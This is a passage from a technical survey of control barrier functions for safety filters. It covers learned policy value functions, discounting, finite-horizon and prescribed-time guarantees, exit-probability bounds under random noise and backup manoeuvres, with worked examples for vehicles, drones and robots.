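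The proof that V is a control barrier function takes two steps. First, V(x) is at least w(x), because the present counts as one of the moments, so every forbidden state has V > 0. Second, V never rises while the system follows π. The rest of a trajectory is part of the whole trajectory, so its worst moment cannot be worse. With the sign reversed, the CBF inequality is

dV/dt ≤ −α(V)

Where V ≤ 0, the right side is zero or positive, and under π the left side is zero or negative. So the policy's own control satisfies the inequality for any π and α. A safety filter built on V can then keep the system in the set V ≤ 0 forever, even if its input comes from any other controller.

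This can work well, as the vehicle braking before a wall shows. Let π be full acceleration away from the wall, and let w = −p, where p is the distance to the wall. A vehicle approaching at velocity v gets no closer than p − v²/2, so V = v²/2 − p, and the vehicle can stop in time exactly when V ≤ 0. In the earlier test, the vehicle started at rest 20 metres away with constant full acceleration towards the wall, and the hand-designed filter first acted when it was too late to stop. With γ = 1, the filter built on V first acts after 3.58 seconds, when the vehicle is 13.6 metres from the wall and needs 6.4 metres to stop. From then on, some permitted acceleration always satisfies the inequality.

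The argument assumes that V is smooth, but in the small system dx/dt = x + u it is not. Under the strongest push towards zero, with w = |x| − 1, V equals |x| − 1 up to |x| = 0.5 and then jumps above zero. The slope of V inside the set gives no indication of this jump, so a filter that relies on it, with γ = 1 and a proposed control of +0.5, lets the state cross 0.5 at a speed of 0.5. The derivation by So and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that V is continuous, but an engineer has to check that assumption for each system and policy.

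An exact V certifies only states that π can keep safe forever. In the drifting system dx/dt = 1 + u, V is positive everywhere, so it certifies no states, although the system can stay safe for a limited time. In the small system, the policy that never pushes has V ≤ 0 only at x = 0, while its limited-duration barrier covers an interval of starting states.

### False solutions and discounting

To train the network, So and colleagues cut trajectories of π into pieces. For each piece they record the first state, the worst score and the last state, and they train the network to satisfy

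V(first state) = max(worst score in the piece, V(last state))

The true V satisfies this equation, but so does any constant at least as large as every score in the data, because both sides then equal that constant. If the constant is positive, the set V ≤ 0 is empty and the filter is useless.

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such false solutions are overly cautious but not unsafe. It studies a similar equation for the best possible policy in discrete time. Any exact solution that is zero or negative somewhere is a valid barrier, and the true value function is the smallest solution, with the largest safe set. The method therefore penalizes high values during training.

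So and colleagues instead discount the future at a rate λ:

V_λ(x) = sup { ∫ λe^(−λs) w(x(s)) ds + e^(−λt) w(x(t)) }, over all t ≥ 0, with the integral running from 0 to t

For each t, the expression in braces is a weighted average of the scores up to t, with the remaining weight on the score at t. The value at the end of a piece of length t is now multiplied by e^(−λt), so an error in that value shrinks as training carries it back to earlier states. A constant no longer satisfies the equation unless the scores are constant. Setting λ to zero restores V, and a very large λ gives w, which takes no account of future states. Training starts with a small positive λ, which So and colleagues gradually lower to zero.

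### The horizon hidden in λ

For any λ above zero, V_λ is no longer a valid barrier. Under π, it grows at the rate

dV_λ/dt = λ(V_λ − w)

whenever V_λ is above w. At the edge of the set V_λ ≤ 0, a safe state has a negative w, so V_λ is rising there and the policy itself carries the state out of the set. So and colleagues describe the choice of λ as implicitly choosing the horizon considered for safety.

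The table uses the small system to illustrate how long that horizon is, with the strongest push as π and |x| − 1, capped at 0.5, as the score. These figures do not come from So and colleagues.

| Discount rate λ | States with V_λ ≤ 0 | Exit time from the edge (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x within ±0.793 | 0.53 |
| 1 | x within ±0.687 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | x within ±0.586 | 1.76 |
| 0.2 | x within ±0.511 | 3.9 |
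| 0.1 | x within ±0.5003 | 7.3 |
| 0 | x within ±0.5 | never |

These times depend on the cap on the score as well as on λ. Lowering the cap from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the time for λ = 1 from 0.99 to 0.78 seconds, even though the dynamics and the safe set stay the same. The definition of a limited-duration barrier, by contrast, includes T explicitly.

A short calculation, also not in So and colleagues' paper, brings the hidden horizon into the open. Suppose that w is never below −M, and let B = V_λ + M. Then B is never negative, and under π it grows at a rate of at most λB, which is the LDCBF inequality with β = λ and α = 0. By the argument behind Ohnishi and colleagues' Theorem 1, if V_λ is smooth enough, the system is safe for at least T from every state with

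V_λ ≤ −M(1 − e^(−λT))

For λ = 0.1 and T = 5 seconds, V_λ must be at most −0.39M. If training becomes unstable before λ reaches zero, the engineer can stop there and still state a finite-duration guarantee, provided there is a known bound on the network's errors.

Later researchers have looked for ways to discount without this side effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that the usual discount stabilizes training but must vanish for the result to be accurate. Their method looks ahead a random number of steps during training and uses a separate parameter to keep the training stable. With a 0.99 chance of continuing at each step, it looks ahead 100 steps on average. They report that it predicted falls and collisions of humanoid robots more accurately than one-step discounting did. To judge accuracy, they assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode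 would stay safe, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

Two other methods keep the discount without moving the boundary of the safe set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a training equation whose solution has the same zero level as the undiscounted one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a policy for safely reaching a base set. The discount makes the reward smaller for later arrivals but doesn't change which states receive one.

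### From a poor policy to a better one

The set V ≤ 0 contains only the states from which π stays safe, so a poor policy gives a small set. To enlarge it, So and colleagues learn V for the first policy, build a safety filter from it, and repeat the procedure with the filtered controller as the new policy. If the functions are exact, the safe set never shrinks. It can grow because the filter uses the slope of V to steer towards states with a lower worst score, which the original policy may never have done.

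This is a form of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Under known conditions, it converges quickly for costs that add up over time. For a worst-moment cost, So and colleagues could not say whether the same holds, but they saw policy iteration converge within a few rounds.

They also found that some discounting helps when the first policy is far from optimal. The small system suggests why. If π never pushes and the score is capped at 0.5, the undiscounted V is 0.5 everywhere except at x = 0, so it has no slope to indicate which direction is safer. With λ = 2, V_λ rises steadily with |x|, so the filter pushes the state back towards zero.

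If π is the best possible policy, V is the infinite-horizon Hamilton–Jacobi value function, up to sign, and the set where V ≤ 0 is the largest control-invariant subset of the safe set. A policy barrier is thus a Hamilton–Jacobi solution that does not require an optimal policy. According to So and colleagues, dropping that requirement helps in practice because evaluating a policy is often more stable and takes less computation than optimising one with deep reinforcement learning.

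### From a double integrator to real drones

So and colleagues compared their method with five others. Two were neural barriers, one trained with a guessed safe region and one designed to respect input limits. The third was a hand-designed higher-order barrier that ignored input limits. The fourth planned a trajectory at every step but did not require it to end in a known invariant set. The fifth computed a barrier by algebraic optimisation, which works only for polynomial dynamics. All the neural networks had three layers of 256 neurons, and the policy barriers went through at most three rounds of policy iteration.

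The first test was a double integrator that had to stay within one unit of the origin. Every method kept some region safe, but only the policy barrier both covered nearly the largest possible region and left the proposed control unchanged elsewhere. In a separate demonstration that started from a poor policy, two iterations were enough to cover almost the whole control-invariant set. The methods differed more on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle whose lean and position both had to stay within limits.

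The F-16 model was the largest system, with 16 state variables. The quadratic program requires the aircraft's motion to depend linearly on the controls, but it does not depend linearly on the throttle. A simple separate controller therefore set the throttle, and the filter adjusted the three remaining controls. The aircraft had to stay within an altitude range while the proposed controller commanded a nose dive into the ground. The policy barrier kept the aircraft safe from a much larger region of starting states than the other methods did. The paper supports this with a plot of one two-dimensional slice of the state space and gives no failure rate for the whole space.

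The clearest numerical result comes from the two-quadcopter simulation. The pair has 12 state variables and had to stay within communication range of each other while avoiding a moving obstacle that could fly faster than they could. The nominal controller flew them in a circle and ignored both constraints. Because the quadcopters responded slowly to commands, the filter had to react well in advance. Policy iteration brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90 percent below the next best method. Some of the sampled states may have been impossible to save, so even a perfect filter might not have reached zero. So and colleagues report two rounds of policy iteration in one place and three in another.

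So and colleagues then flew two real drones while a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, walked around as the obstacle. The filter changed unsafe commands so that the drones avoided Spot and stayed in range. They report neither the number of flights nor a failure rate, so the test shows that the filter can run on real hardware but not how reliable it is.

None of these tests proves that the system will stay safe forever. So and colleagues name three ways to check a trained network: verification software, systematic sampling and statistical bounds on its error at new states. The method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Model errors caused no major problems on the drones, but So and colleagues warn that such errors could make the filter unsafe.

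### Why a small error ends the endless guarantee

An exact V stays constant under π until the trajectory reaches its worst moment. At the edge of the set, where V = 0, the inequality therefore holds with no slack, and any error in the wrong direction violates it.

Suppose a learned V is positive at every forbidden state but satisfies only dV/dt ≤ ε under π. V can then rise through every level at rate ε, so a stricter threshold does not restore the guarantee of permanent safety, though it does lengthen the time for which safety is guaranteed. If the filter enforces dV/dt ≤ ε, a system that starts at V = −0.5 with ε = 0.05 stays safe for at least 10 seconds. With ε = 0.005, it stays safe for at least 100 seconds.

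A limited-duration barrier with a residual still gives the same kind of guarantee, but for fewer states or a shorter T. A policy barrier with a persistent error no longer gives a guarantee that holds forever, so the engineer has to use a proven bound on that error to work out how long the guarantee holds.

He and colleagues avoid the problem for one kind of learned barrier by building in slack. They assume an expert controller that steers the system safely to a terminal set from some unknown set of starting states. They then train a function so that, under the expert, its value at the next step is at most β times its present value, with β below 1. If the errors never exceed ε, the system stays safe forever, provided that the designer tightens the constraints by

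2ε/(1 − β)

As β approaches 1, the required tightening grows without limit. The maximum-over-time function has β = 1, so He and colleagues exclude it from this result. They also exclude it because, without a discount, training errors may grow without bound.

For a simulated vehicle among obstacles, they chose β = 0.1 and measured ε = 0.083 at the training samples. The formula then requires a tightening of 0.184, and they used 0.2. Because they checked ε only at samples, they claim safety with high probability, not certainty.

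### Learning without equations of motion

The function from He et al. takes both a state and a control as input. A filter can therefore compare controls directly, without a model that predicts where each one leads. This avoids errors from such a model, but the function has more inputs and needs more training data. Collecting that data also involves unsafe trials, unless the data comes from a simulator.

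In their main comparison, they used a version trained by reinforcement learning on the worst-moment cost, which has no formal guarantee. They started the vehicle from 141 states that both this filter and a filter based on a learned model classed as safe. The table shows the share of runs that met every constraint:

| Proposed controller | No filter | Filter with a learned model | Filter without a model |
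|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the goal, ignoring obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, ignoring constraints | 71% | 79% | 96% |

The 96 percent corresponds to five failures. An exact function would have allowed none, because every run began inside the set that the function marked as safe forever. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes learning a control barrier function this way, while the system is running, as an open challenge.

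*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the weaker claim that its learned values give a lower bound on the expected time to failure. This is closer to an exit time than to a guarantee of permanent safety.

Sometimes nobody can write down which states are unsafe, as with following too closely in traffic. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, infer these states from expert behavior. They compare safe demonstrations with what a known controller would do if it ignored safety, and label the states that only the experts avoided as unsafe. They then train an ordinary neural barrier on those labels. The method requires known dynamics and demonstrations that cover the safe states well, and it has no proof of correctness.

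On a simulated inverted pendulum, the filtered system entered the forbidden region in 0.2 percent of runs. On a quadrotor with six state variables, the collision rate was 17.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for a barrier trained with the true labels. Most of the collisions therefore came from errors in inferring the constraint. Two earlier methods of learning from demonstrations still did much worse, with collision rates of 66 and 75 percent.

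### Using the equation as the training target

If the dynamics are known, a network can also learn directly from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, without trajectories or a policy. In *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024) train the network to reduce the equation's residual. They multiply each future safety margin by a positive, time-dependent factor. The factor cannot change the margin's sign, so an exact solution keeps the largest control-invariant set.

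For a simulated aircraft with seven state variables, the set that Manda and colleagues learned filled 70 percent of the available safe volume, and the average violation of the barrier inequality was 0.081. When they trained only against violations, the average fell to 0.0003, but the set shrank to less than a hundred-thousandth of the volume, the nearly empty result that So and colleagues had warned about. Manda and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the learned set is invariant.

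### Simulating the policy instead of training a network

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024), in *Safety on the Fly*, compute the value function while the machine runs. They simulate the policy from the current state for T seconds and take the worst score. The result is a valid barrier for all time if the worst moment comes before T from every state it marks as safe. A policy that brings the machine to a safe stop within T meets this condition.

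Because the simulation advances in steps, the worst moment usually falls between two of them, which can make the slope of V badly wrong even when its value is nearly right. Knoedler and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve through the simulated scores and take its maximum. They also extend the method to bounded disturbances, and used this version on a real quadcopter to allow for errors in its model.

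If T is too short, a simulation that finds no violation guarantees safety for only T seconds, and only if the machine follows the simulated policy exactly. For example, a vehicle that starts 7 metres from the wall, approaching at 4 metres per second, is a metre away after two seconds of full braking. A two-second simulation marks the starting state as safe, but the vehicle hits the wall after 2.59 seconds. A horizon of just over four seconds would be long enough for every speed up to 4 metres per second.

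## Guarantees with a fixed end time, with and without random noise

The LDCBF condition does not depend on time, but an engineer who knows when safety will no longer be needed can use a barrier function that also takes time as an input and loosens as the deadline approaches. Similar functions work for systems with random noise, where a controller often cannot guarantee safety forever. The engineer must instead aim for a low *exit probability*, the chance that the system leaves the safe set before a stated time.

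### A barrier function of state and time

A *time-dependent barrier certificate* is a smooth function v(x, t) for a system whose controller is already fixed. It has to meet three conditions between time 0 and time T:

v(x, 0) < 0 at every starting state

v(x, t) ≥ 0 at every state on the edge of the safe set

dv/dt ≤ 0 along the motion, whatever the disturbance does

Since v starts below zero and never rises, the system cannot reach the edge before T.

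An LDCBF can be turned into such a certificate. Suppose that a policy keeps dB/dt ≤ βB throughout the safe set, as the policy behind a value function does. Then

v(x, t) = B(x)e^(β(T − t)) − L/β

meets all three conditions for starting states strictly inside C_T. The exponential factor shrinks at the rate β, which cancels the growth of B. This is a short calculation and not a published result.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* that every system safe up to time T has a time-dependent certificate. They assume that the safe set is open and bounded and that the set of starting states is closed and bounded. The dynamics must be locally Lipschitz, and the disturbance must enter them linearly and take values in a closed, bounded and convex set.

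The proof starts from the value function V(x, t), the worst safety score that any disturbance can cause between t and T, where negative scores are safe. V never rises along a trajectory, because the time left until T only gets shorter. If the system is safe, V is at most −δ on the starting set, for some positive δ. But V can have kinks, so it may not be smooth enough to serve as the certificate.

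Li and colleagues therefore take a smooth function w that stays within ε of V and rises by at most ε per second. Then they tilt it and lift it:

v(x, t) = w(x, t) − 2εt + 2(T + 1)ε

The tilt makes v fall by at least ε per second. The lift keeps v above zero at the edge of the safe set, and if ε is small compared with δ/T, v is still negative on the starting set. The proof works only for finite T because the lift grows with T.

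The finite horizon also removes the jump that So and colleagues' value function has at |x| = 0.5 in the system dx/dt = x + u. Just beyond |x| = 0.5, the finite-horizon value function rises with a slope of e^T at time 0, which is about 2.7 for T = 1 and 22,000 for T = 10. A network could learn the first slope easily, but the second would look almost like a jump.

The certificate in the proof meets every condition with some margin, so a neural network that matches it and its slopes closely enough is also a certificate. So if training fails on a system that is safe up to T, the cause is the network or the training, not the lack of a certificate. But the theorem does not help find the certificate, and it covers only systems with a fixed controller.

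### Safety until the light turns green

A driver has to stay behind the line at a red light only until it turns green. An ordinary barrier function would keep slowing the car as it approaches the line, even if the light is about to change. *Prescribed-Time Safety Design for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems* (Abel, Steeves and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter for *prescribed-time safety*, which enforces safety up to a chosen time T and then returns control to the operator. Its other examples include a robot that hands an object to a person. A safety rule with no end time would never let the robot complete the handover.

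The filter replaces the constant rate γ of an ordinary CBF with one that grows without limit as the deadline approaches:

dh/dt ≥ −cμ(t)h, with μ(t) = 1/(1 − t/T)²

Integrating this gives a lower limit on h:

h(t) ≥ h(0) · exp(−ct/(1 − t/T))

The right side is positive until T and reaches zero at T. A car's accelerator affects the distance to the line only indirectly, so Abel and colleagues apply the rule twice. The first application limits the speed according to the distance, and the second limits the acceleration so that the speed stays within that limit.

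In one of their simulations, a car starts 4 metres before the line at 2 metres per second, with T = 4 seconds and c = 0.6. By the formula above, the car may be as close as 0.36 metres to the line after two seconds and 3 millimetres after three. An ordinary filter with the constant rate 0.6 would keep it at least 0.66 metres from the line after three seconds and 0.36 metres away when the light changes. Abel and colleagues found that the ordinary filter restricted the car too much at this rate. At a rate of 3.2, it intervened at about the same time as their filter, but with much higher jerk (the rate of change of acceleration).

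If the filter is still holding the car back at the deadline T, the car reaches the line with zero speed and acceleration. The filter then blends the driver's command back in over a short period (half a second in this simulation). If the car is still short of the line at T, the driver regains control immediately.

Abel and colleagues contrast their method, prescribed-time safety, with limited-duration safety. Theirs works from any safe starting state, while the starting set for limited-duration safety shrinks as T grows. This difference comes from their assumption, which they acknowledge, that the actuators have no limits. The vehicle from the braking example can slow down by only 1 metre per second squared. If it starts 8 metres from the line at 8 metres per second, it crosses after 1.07 seconds even under full braking, so no filter can keep it safe. With limited actuators, the starting set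 for prescribed-time safety also shrinks as T grows.

A fixed end time can still help a vehicle with weak brakes. At 8 metres from the line and 4.2 metres per second, the same vehicle needs 8.8 metres to stop, so it can't stay safe if crossing the line is never allowed. Under full braking it crosses the line after 2.9 seconds, which is safe if the light turns green before then.

The growing rate also makes the filter sensitive to measurement errors near the deadline. Abel and colleagues cap μ at 1,000 in their simulations, which use time steps of 0.00001 s. At that cap, their formula implies that a 1 mm error in the car's position shifts the filter's acceleration limit by about 370 m/s². They leave the effects of estimation errors, persistent disturbances and sampled control to future work.

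Control theorists have also extended prescribed-time filters to machines with unknown dynamics. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to learn the unknown part from data. The controller can then keep the machine in a safe region, or return it to one, within a set time window. They tested this method on a simulated robotic arm.

### Why constant noise rules out safety forever

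So far, every disturbance has had a known maximum. Random noise often has none. The usual model adds a random term to the dynamics:

dx = F(x)dt + σdW

F(x) is the motion without noise under a fixed controller, σ is the noise strength, and W is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path. Over t seconds, W changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation √t.

In the simplest case, F = 0, σ = 0.1, the state starts at x = 0 and the safe set is |x| < 1. Over 100 seconds, the noise moves the state by an amount with standard deviation 1. The chance of a move larger than 2 is 4.6 percent, and a move that large leaves the safe set from any point in it. The chance of staying inside for n periods of 100 seconds is therefore at most 0.954ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows, so the state is certain to leave the safe set eventually.

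Noise of strength σ raises the average of x² by σ² per second, which is 0.01 here. The state exits when x² reaches 1, so the average exit time is 1/0.01 = 100 seconds.

With random noise, a controller of limited strength can only delay the exit, but the delay may be very long. Adding noise to the small system gives dx = (x + u)dt + σdW. If the controller always pushes towards zero as hard as it can, the average exit time from x = 0 is about 800 years for σ = 0.1 and about seven minutes for σ = 0.2. Both systems are certain to fail eventually, although without noise any state within ±0.5 would be safe forever. Engineers need to know how likely an exit is during the time that the machine will run.

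### Claims of safety with probability one

The argument above assumes that the push is limited and the noise is equally strong everywhere. If the noise fades to zero at the edge of the safe set, or if the push can grow without limit there, the system may stay inside forever. For σ = 0.1, an inward push of 0.005/d at a distance d from the edge is just enough to keep it inside. That push is 0.5, the full strength of the small system's actuator, at a distance of 0.01, and 5 at a distance of 0.001.

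*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) gives two conditions meant to guarantee safety with probability one. The first uses a *reciprocal* barrier function, which rises to infinity at the edge of the safe set, and limits its expected growth rate. For the function 1/d and constant noise of 0.1, this requires a push of about 0.01/d near the edge. This is consistent with the argument above because Clark places no limit on the control.

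Clark's second condition uses an ordinary h, which is zero at the edge, and requires

expected rate of change of h ≥ −h

According to Clark's Theorem 3, a system that meets this condition stays in the set h ≥ 0 forever with probability one. The system dx = −x dt + dW, with h = 1 − x² and no control, is a counterexample. The drift raises h at the rate 2x², and the noise lowers it at an average rate of 1, so the expected rate of change is 2x² − 1. This is never less than −h, which is x² − 1, so the condition holds everywhere. But in the long run x has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one half, so it is outside ±1 about 16 percent of the time.

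The condition keeps only the average of h above zero. In the example, the long-run average is 0.5 because the many runs near the centre outweigh the runs outside. Without noise, each starting state has one trajectory, so the average equals the actual value and the ordinary CBF inequality is enough. With noise, an engineer who averages that inequality constrains only the average of h, and has to derive an exit probability from it separately.

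### From expected growth to an exit probability

Let B be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose its expected growth rate is at most c per second throughout the safe set. Then add an allowance for the growth still to come:

W(x, t) = B(x) + c(T − t)

On average, B gains at most c per second and the allowance loses exactly c, so W does not rise on average. A random quantity with this property is called a *supermartingale*. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at W₀ has a chance of at most W₀ of ever reaching 1. If the system leaves the safe set before T, then W reaches at least 1. Therefore

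exit probability by time T ≤ B(x₀) + cT

For the Brownian motion above, let B = x². Its expected growth rate is 0.01, so from x = 0 the bound is 0.01T. The true probabilities come from the exact solution for Brownian motion:

| Time T (seconds) | Bound from B = x² | True exit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 |

The bound is about 30 times too high at 10 seconds, and by 100 seconds it no longer says anything.

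A limit on growth that allows for the size of B, as the LDCBF inequality does, can give a much better result. If the expected growth rate is at most βB + c, the same argument with a different allowance gives

exit probability by time T ≤ B(x₀)e^(βT) + (c/β)(e^(βT) − 1)

For the Brownian motion, the function B = cosh(10x)/cosh(10) is nearly flat around zero and rises steeply near the edges. It satisfies the condition with β = 0.5 and c = 0, and it lowers the bound at 10 seconds from 0.10 to 0.013.

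The same expression applies to systems without noise. If dB/dt ≤ βB + c in such a system, the expression gives the highest value B can reach by time T, so the system is certain to be safe as long as that value is below 1. With noise, the expression gives an upper limit on the probability of exit by time T. For example, if β = 0, c = 0.01 and B starts at zero, a system without noise is safe for 100 seconds. A noisy system with the same values has at most a 10 percent probability of exit within 10 seconds, and no guarantee at 100 seconds.

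The per-second allowance c therefore plays the same role as the residual in the noiseless case. For a learned B, it has to cover both the network's residual and the average growth from the noise. If a network had a residual of 0.01 on top of the 0.01 from the noise, the first bound would double to 0.20 at 10 seconds. To keep the exit probability below 1 percent for an hour, c could be no more than about 0.000003 per second. As with the residual, someone has to prove this limit over the whole safe set. The proof is harder because the noise term depends on the curvature of B as well as its slope, and the curvature of a ReLU network is undefined at its sharp edges.

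### How close the bounds come

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, tightened the bound for systems that return towards the centre by themselves. They credit the bound B(x₀) + cT to work by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012, and they build on results that Harold Kushner published in the 1960s. Their condition gives credit for the restoring motion:

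expected growth rate of B ≤ −aB + c

If c is no larger than a, then

exit probability by time T ≤ 1 − (1 − B(x₀))e^(−cT)

This bound never exceeds 1 and is never worse than the older bound, B(x₀) + cT. A slightly more complicated formula covers larger values of c. In the system dx = −x dt + dW, the function B = x² has an expected growth rate of −2B + 1. Starting from x = 0, the new bound at one second is 0.63, while the older one is 1.

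Santoyo and colleagues search for B by computer instead of choosing it by hand. They look for a polynomial that meets the conditions using *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For the system dx = −x dt + σdW over one second, they used polynomials of degree 16 and compared the resulting bound with 5,000 simulated runs. Their bound was lower than the one from Steinhardt and Tedrake's method, which became useless under strong noise.

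For a population model that moves in discrete steps, they report both the bound and the simulated exit probability over two steps:

| Noise strength σ | Bound | Simulated exit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.118 |

The bounds are 5 to 12 times too high, even over only two steps. The same method can search for a controller. For an oscillating system with two state variables, the bound without control was between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the noise, and the method found controllers that reduced it to 0.10. When the bound is far too high, a controller found this way may use more control effort than the real risk justifies. In the one-dimensional system, raising the degree of the polynomial reduced the control gain needed for a given bound, until further increases made no difference.

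The search takes place before the machine runs and becomes slow when the system has many state variables. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, instead apply a filter at every time step and derive a bound for the filtered system. Let h be at most M, and suppose the filter ensures that

average of h at the next step ≥ a × (present value of h), with a between 0 and 1

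Then the chance of leaving the set h ≥ 0 within K steps is at most

1 − (h(x₀)/M)a^K

With a = 0.99 and the best possible start, the bound is 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100. Cosner and colleagues also bound the probability that h falls below −γ for any positive γ, which means that the state leaves a somewhat larger set. This second bound is lower, and it is the counterpart of input-to-state safety for systems with random noise.

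Ordinary filters predict the average next state and evaluate h there, which overestimates safety whenever h curves downwards. For example, if h = 1 − x² and the average next state is zero, the filter computes h = 1. Noise in either direction lowers h, so its true average is 1 − σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Cosner and colleagues correct for this gap by subtracting a term that they calculate from the curvature of h and the noise variance.

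Cosner and colleagues tested the corrected filter on three simulated systems. In 500 runs of a fourth, a controller pushed a point mass hard towards the wall of a square region. The h for the square has sharp edges, which makes the correction hard to calculate, so they enforced a cautious approximation of the condition on the average of h. With this filter, the mass left the region less often and by smaller distances than with one that ignored the noise. The proven bound was far above the observed exit rate, and they call it quite conservative.

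The largest test used a detailed simulation of a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom, which walked along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. The filter used a simpler model that tracked only the robot's position and heading. Cosner and colleagues treated the difference between the two models as random noise, and estimated its average and variance from 15 minutes of simulated walking. In 50 runs per controller, the corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations, though it still had some.

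The bound does not strictly apply to the walking robot, because it assumes that the noise is independent from step to step. A simplified model's error depends on the state, so if the robot keeps returning to the same gait near the edge of the path, the error may be the same each time. Subtracting the average error removes only the constant part of the bias. An engineer could treat the part that varies with the state as a residual and add its maximum to the allowance for noise.

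### Conditions that a safe noisy system always meets

A loose bound may mean that the system is risky or only that B was a poor choice. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a good enough B always exists. This is the counterpart, for systems with random noise, of the result by Li and colleagues.

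Xue starts from the survival probability u(x, t), the chance that a system starting at x stays in the safe set for t seconds. This function satisfies a differential equation similar to the one for heat flow. It equals 1 at time zero and 0 at the edge of the safe set. Inside the set, the rate at which u changes with t equals the expected rate at which u changes as the system moves from x, with t held fixed. Solving the equation exactly is hard for most systems, so Xue replaces the equalities with inequalities. Any function that satisfies them proves that the exit probability stays below a chosen threshold.

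Conversely, if the true exit probability is below the threshold by some margin at every starting state, some polynomial satisfies the inequalities. For the Brownian motion above, some polynomial in x and t therefore proves an exit probability below 0.004 at 10 seconds, where x² proved only a bound of 0.10. If the dynamics and the sets have polynomial descriptions, a sum-of-squares search over increasing degrees will eventually find such a polynomial, under standard technical conditions. An engineer does not know the required degree in advance, so a search that stops at a low degree without finding a polynomial does not show that the exit probability exceeds the threshold.

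The assumptions exclude many machines. The safe set must be bounded and have a smooth boundary, so a region with corners does not qualify. The noise must also act in every direction at every state. In a vehicle, random forces usually disturb the velocity directly and the position only through the velocity, which violates this assumption, as does the oscillating system of Santoyo and colleagues for the same reason. Xue needs the assumption to prove that a suitable barrier function exists, but using a barrier function to prove safety does not require it, so the bounds of Santoyo and colleagues still apply to their system.

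An upper bound on the exit probability is more useful alongside a lower bound, which shows how much of the remaining risk is real. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives such a lower bound for discrete-time systems by bounding the probability of staying safe from above. Earlier conditions of this kind required the barrier function to be bounded. On an unbounded region, the only polynomials that meet this requirement are constants, which give useless bounds. Xue and colleagues remove the requirement, so the polynomial search also works for unbounded regions.

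For continuous-time systems, another guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target set by time T without first leaving the safe set. A robot that must dock before its battery runs out needs this stronger guarantee, because it could have a low probability of leaving the safe set and still fail to dock by T.

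## Backup manoeuvres: turning a finite prediction into safety forever

A safety guarantee that lasts T seconds becomes permanent if the machine ends those seconds in a place where it can stay safely. *Backup barrier functions* use this by simulating a fallback manoeuvre over the next few seconds, while the machine runs, and checking that it ends in such a place. As long as the check succeeds, the machine can fall back on the manoeuvre and stay safe indefinitely.

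### One short simulation, no time limit

The engineer supplies a *backup policy* π, which is a fallback controller such as full braking, and a *terminal set* S₀ inside the safe set O. Under π, a state that starts in S₀ never leaves it. From the current state x, the computer simulates π for T seconds. Let x_π(τ) be the simulated state after τ seconds. The state x belongs to the backup-safe set S if

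x_π(τ) is in O for all τ from 0 to T, and x_π(T) is in S₀

S is control-invariant because a machine that starts in S and follows π stays in S forever. To prove this, suppose the machine starts at x in S and reaches y after following π for any s ≥ 0 seconds. Following π from y continues the same path, so the next T seconds run from time s to time s + T of the path from x. Up to time T, that path is in O because x is in S. From time T onwards, it is in S₀, which it cannot leave and which lies inside O. The path from y therefore stays in O for T seconds and ends in S₀, so y is in S.

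Without a terminal set, the braking vehicle in the earlier example passed a two-second simulation and then hit the wall. If the terminal set S₀ contains only states in which the vehicle is at rest or moving away from the wall, the starting state fails the same simulation, because the vehicle is still approaching at 2 metres per second after two seconds.

In the small system dx/dt = x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5, let the terminal set be |x| ≤ 0.4 and the backup control −1.25x, capped at 0.5 in size. (The calculations for this system and for the vehicle are illustrations, not published results.) Inside the terminal set, dx/dt = −0.25x, so the state moves towards zero and never leaves. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the backup control is −0.5, and the distance to 0.5 grows by a factor of e every second. The state reaches 0.4 within T seconds if

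|x| ≤ 0.5 − 0.1e^(−T)

This limit is 0.463 for T = 1, 0.486 for T = 2 and 0.495 for T = 3. As T increases, the backup-safe set grows towards ±0.5, while the set of states that some control can keep safe for T shrinks towards ±0.5. A short horizon therefore makes a filter with a terminal set too cautious, but lets a filter without one accept states that are bound to fail.

### Two ways to build the filter

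Any controller can drive the machine as long as the state stays in S. The usual filter is a quadratic program that imposes a barrier inequality at every instant of the simulated path:

d/dt h(x_π(τ)) ≥ −α(h(x_π(τ))), for all τ from 0 to T

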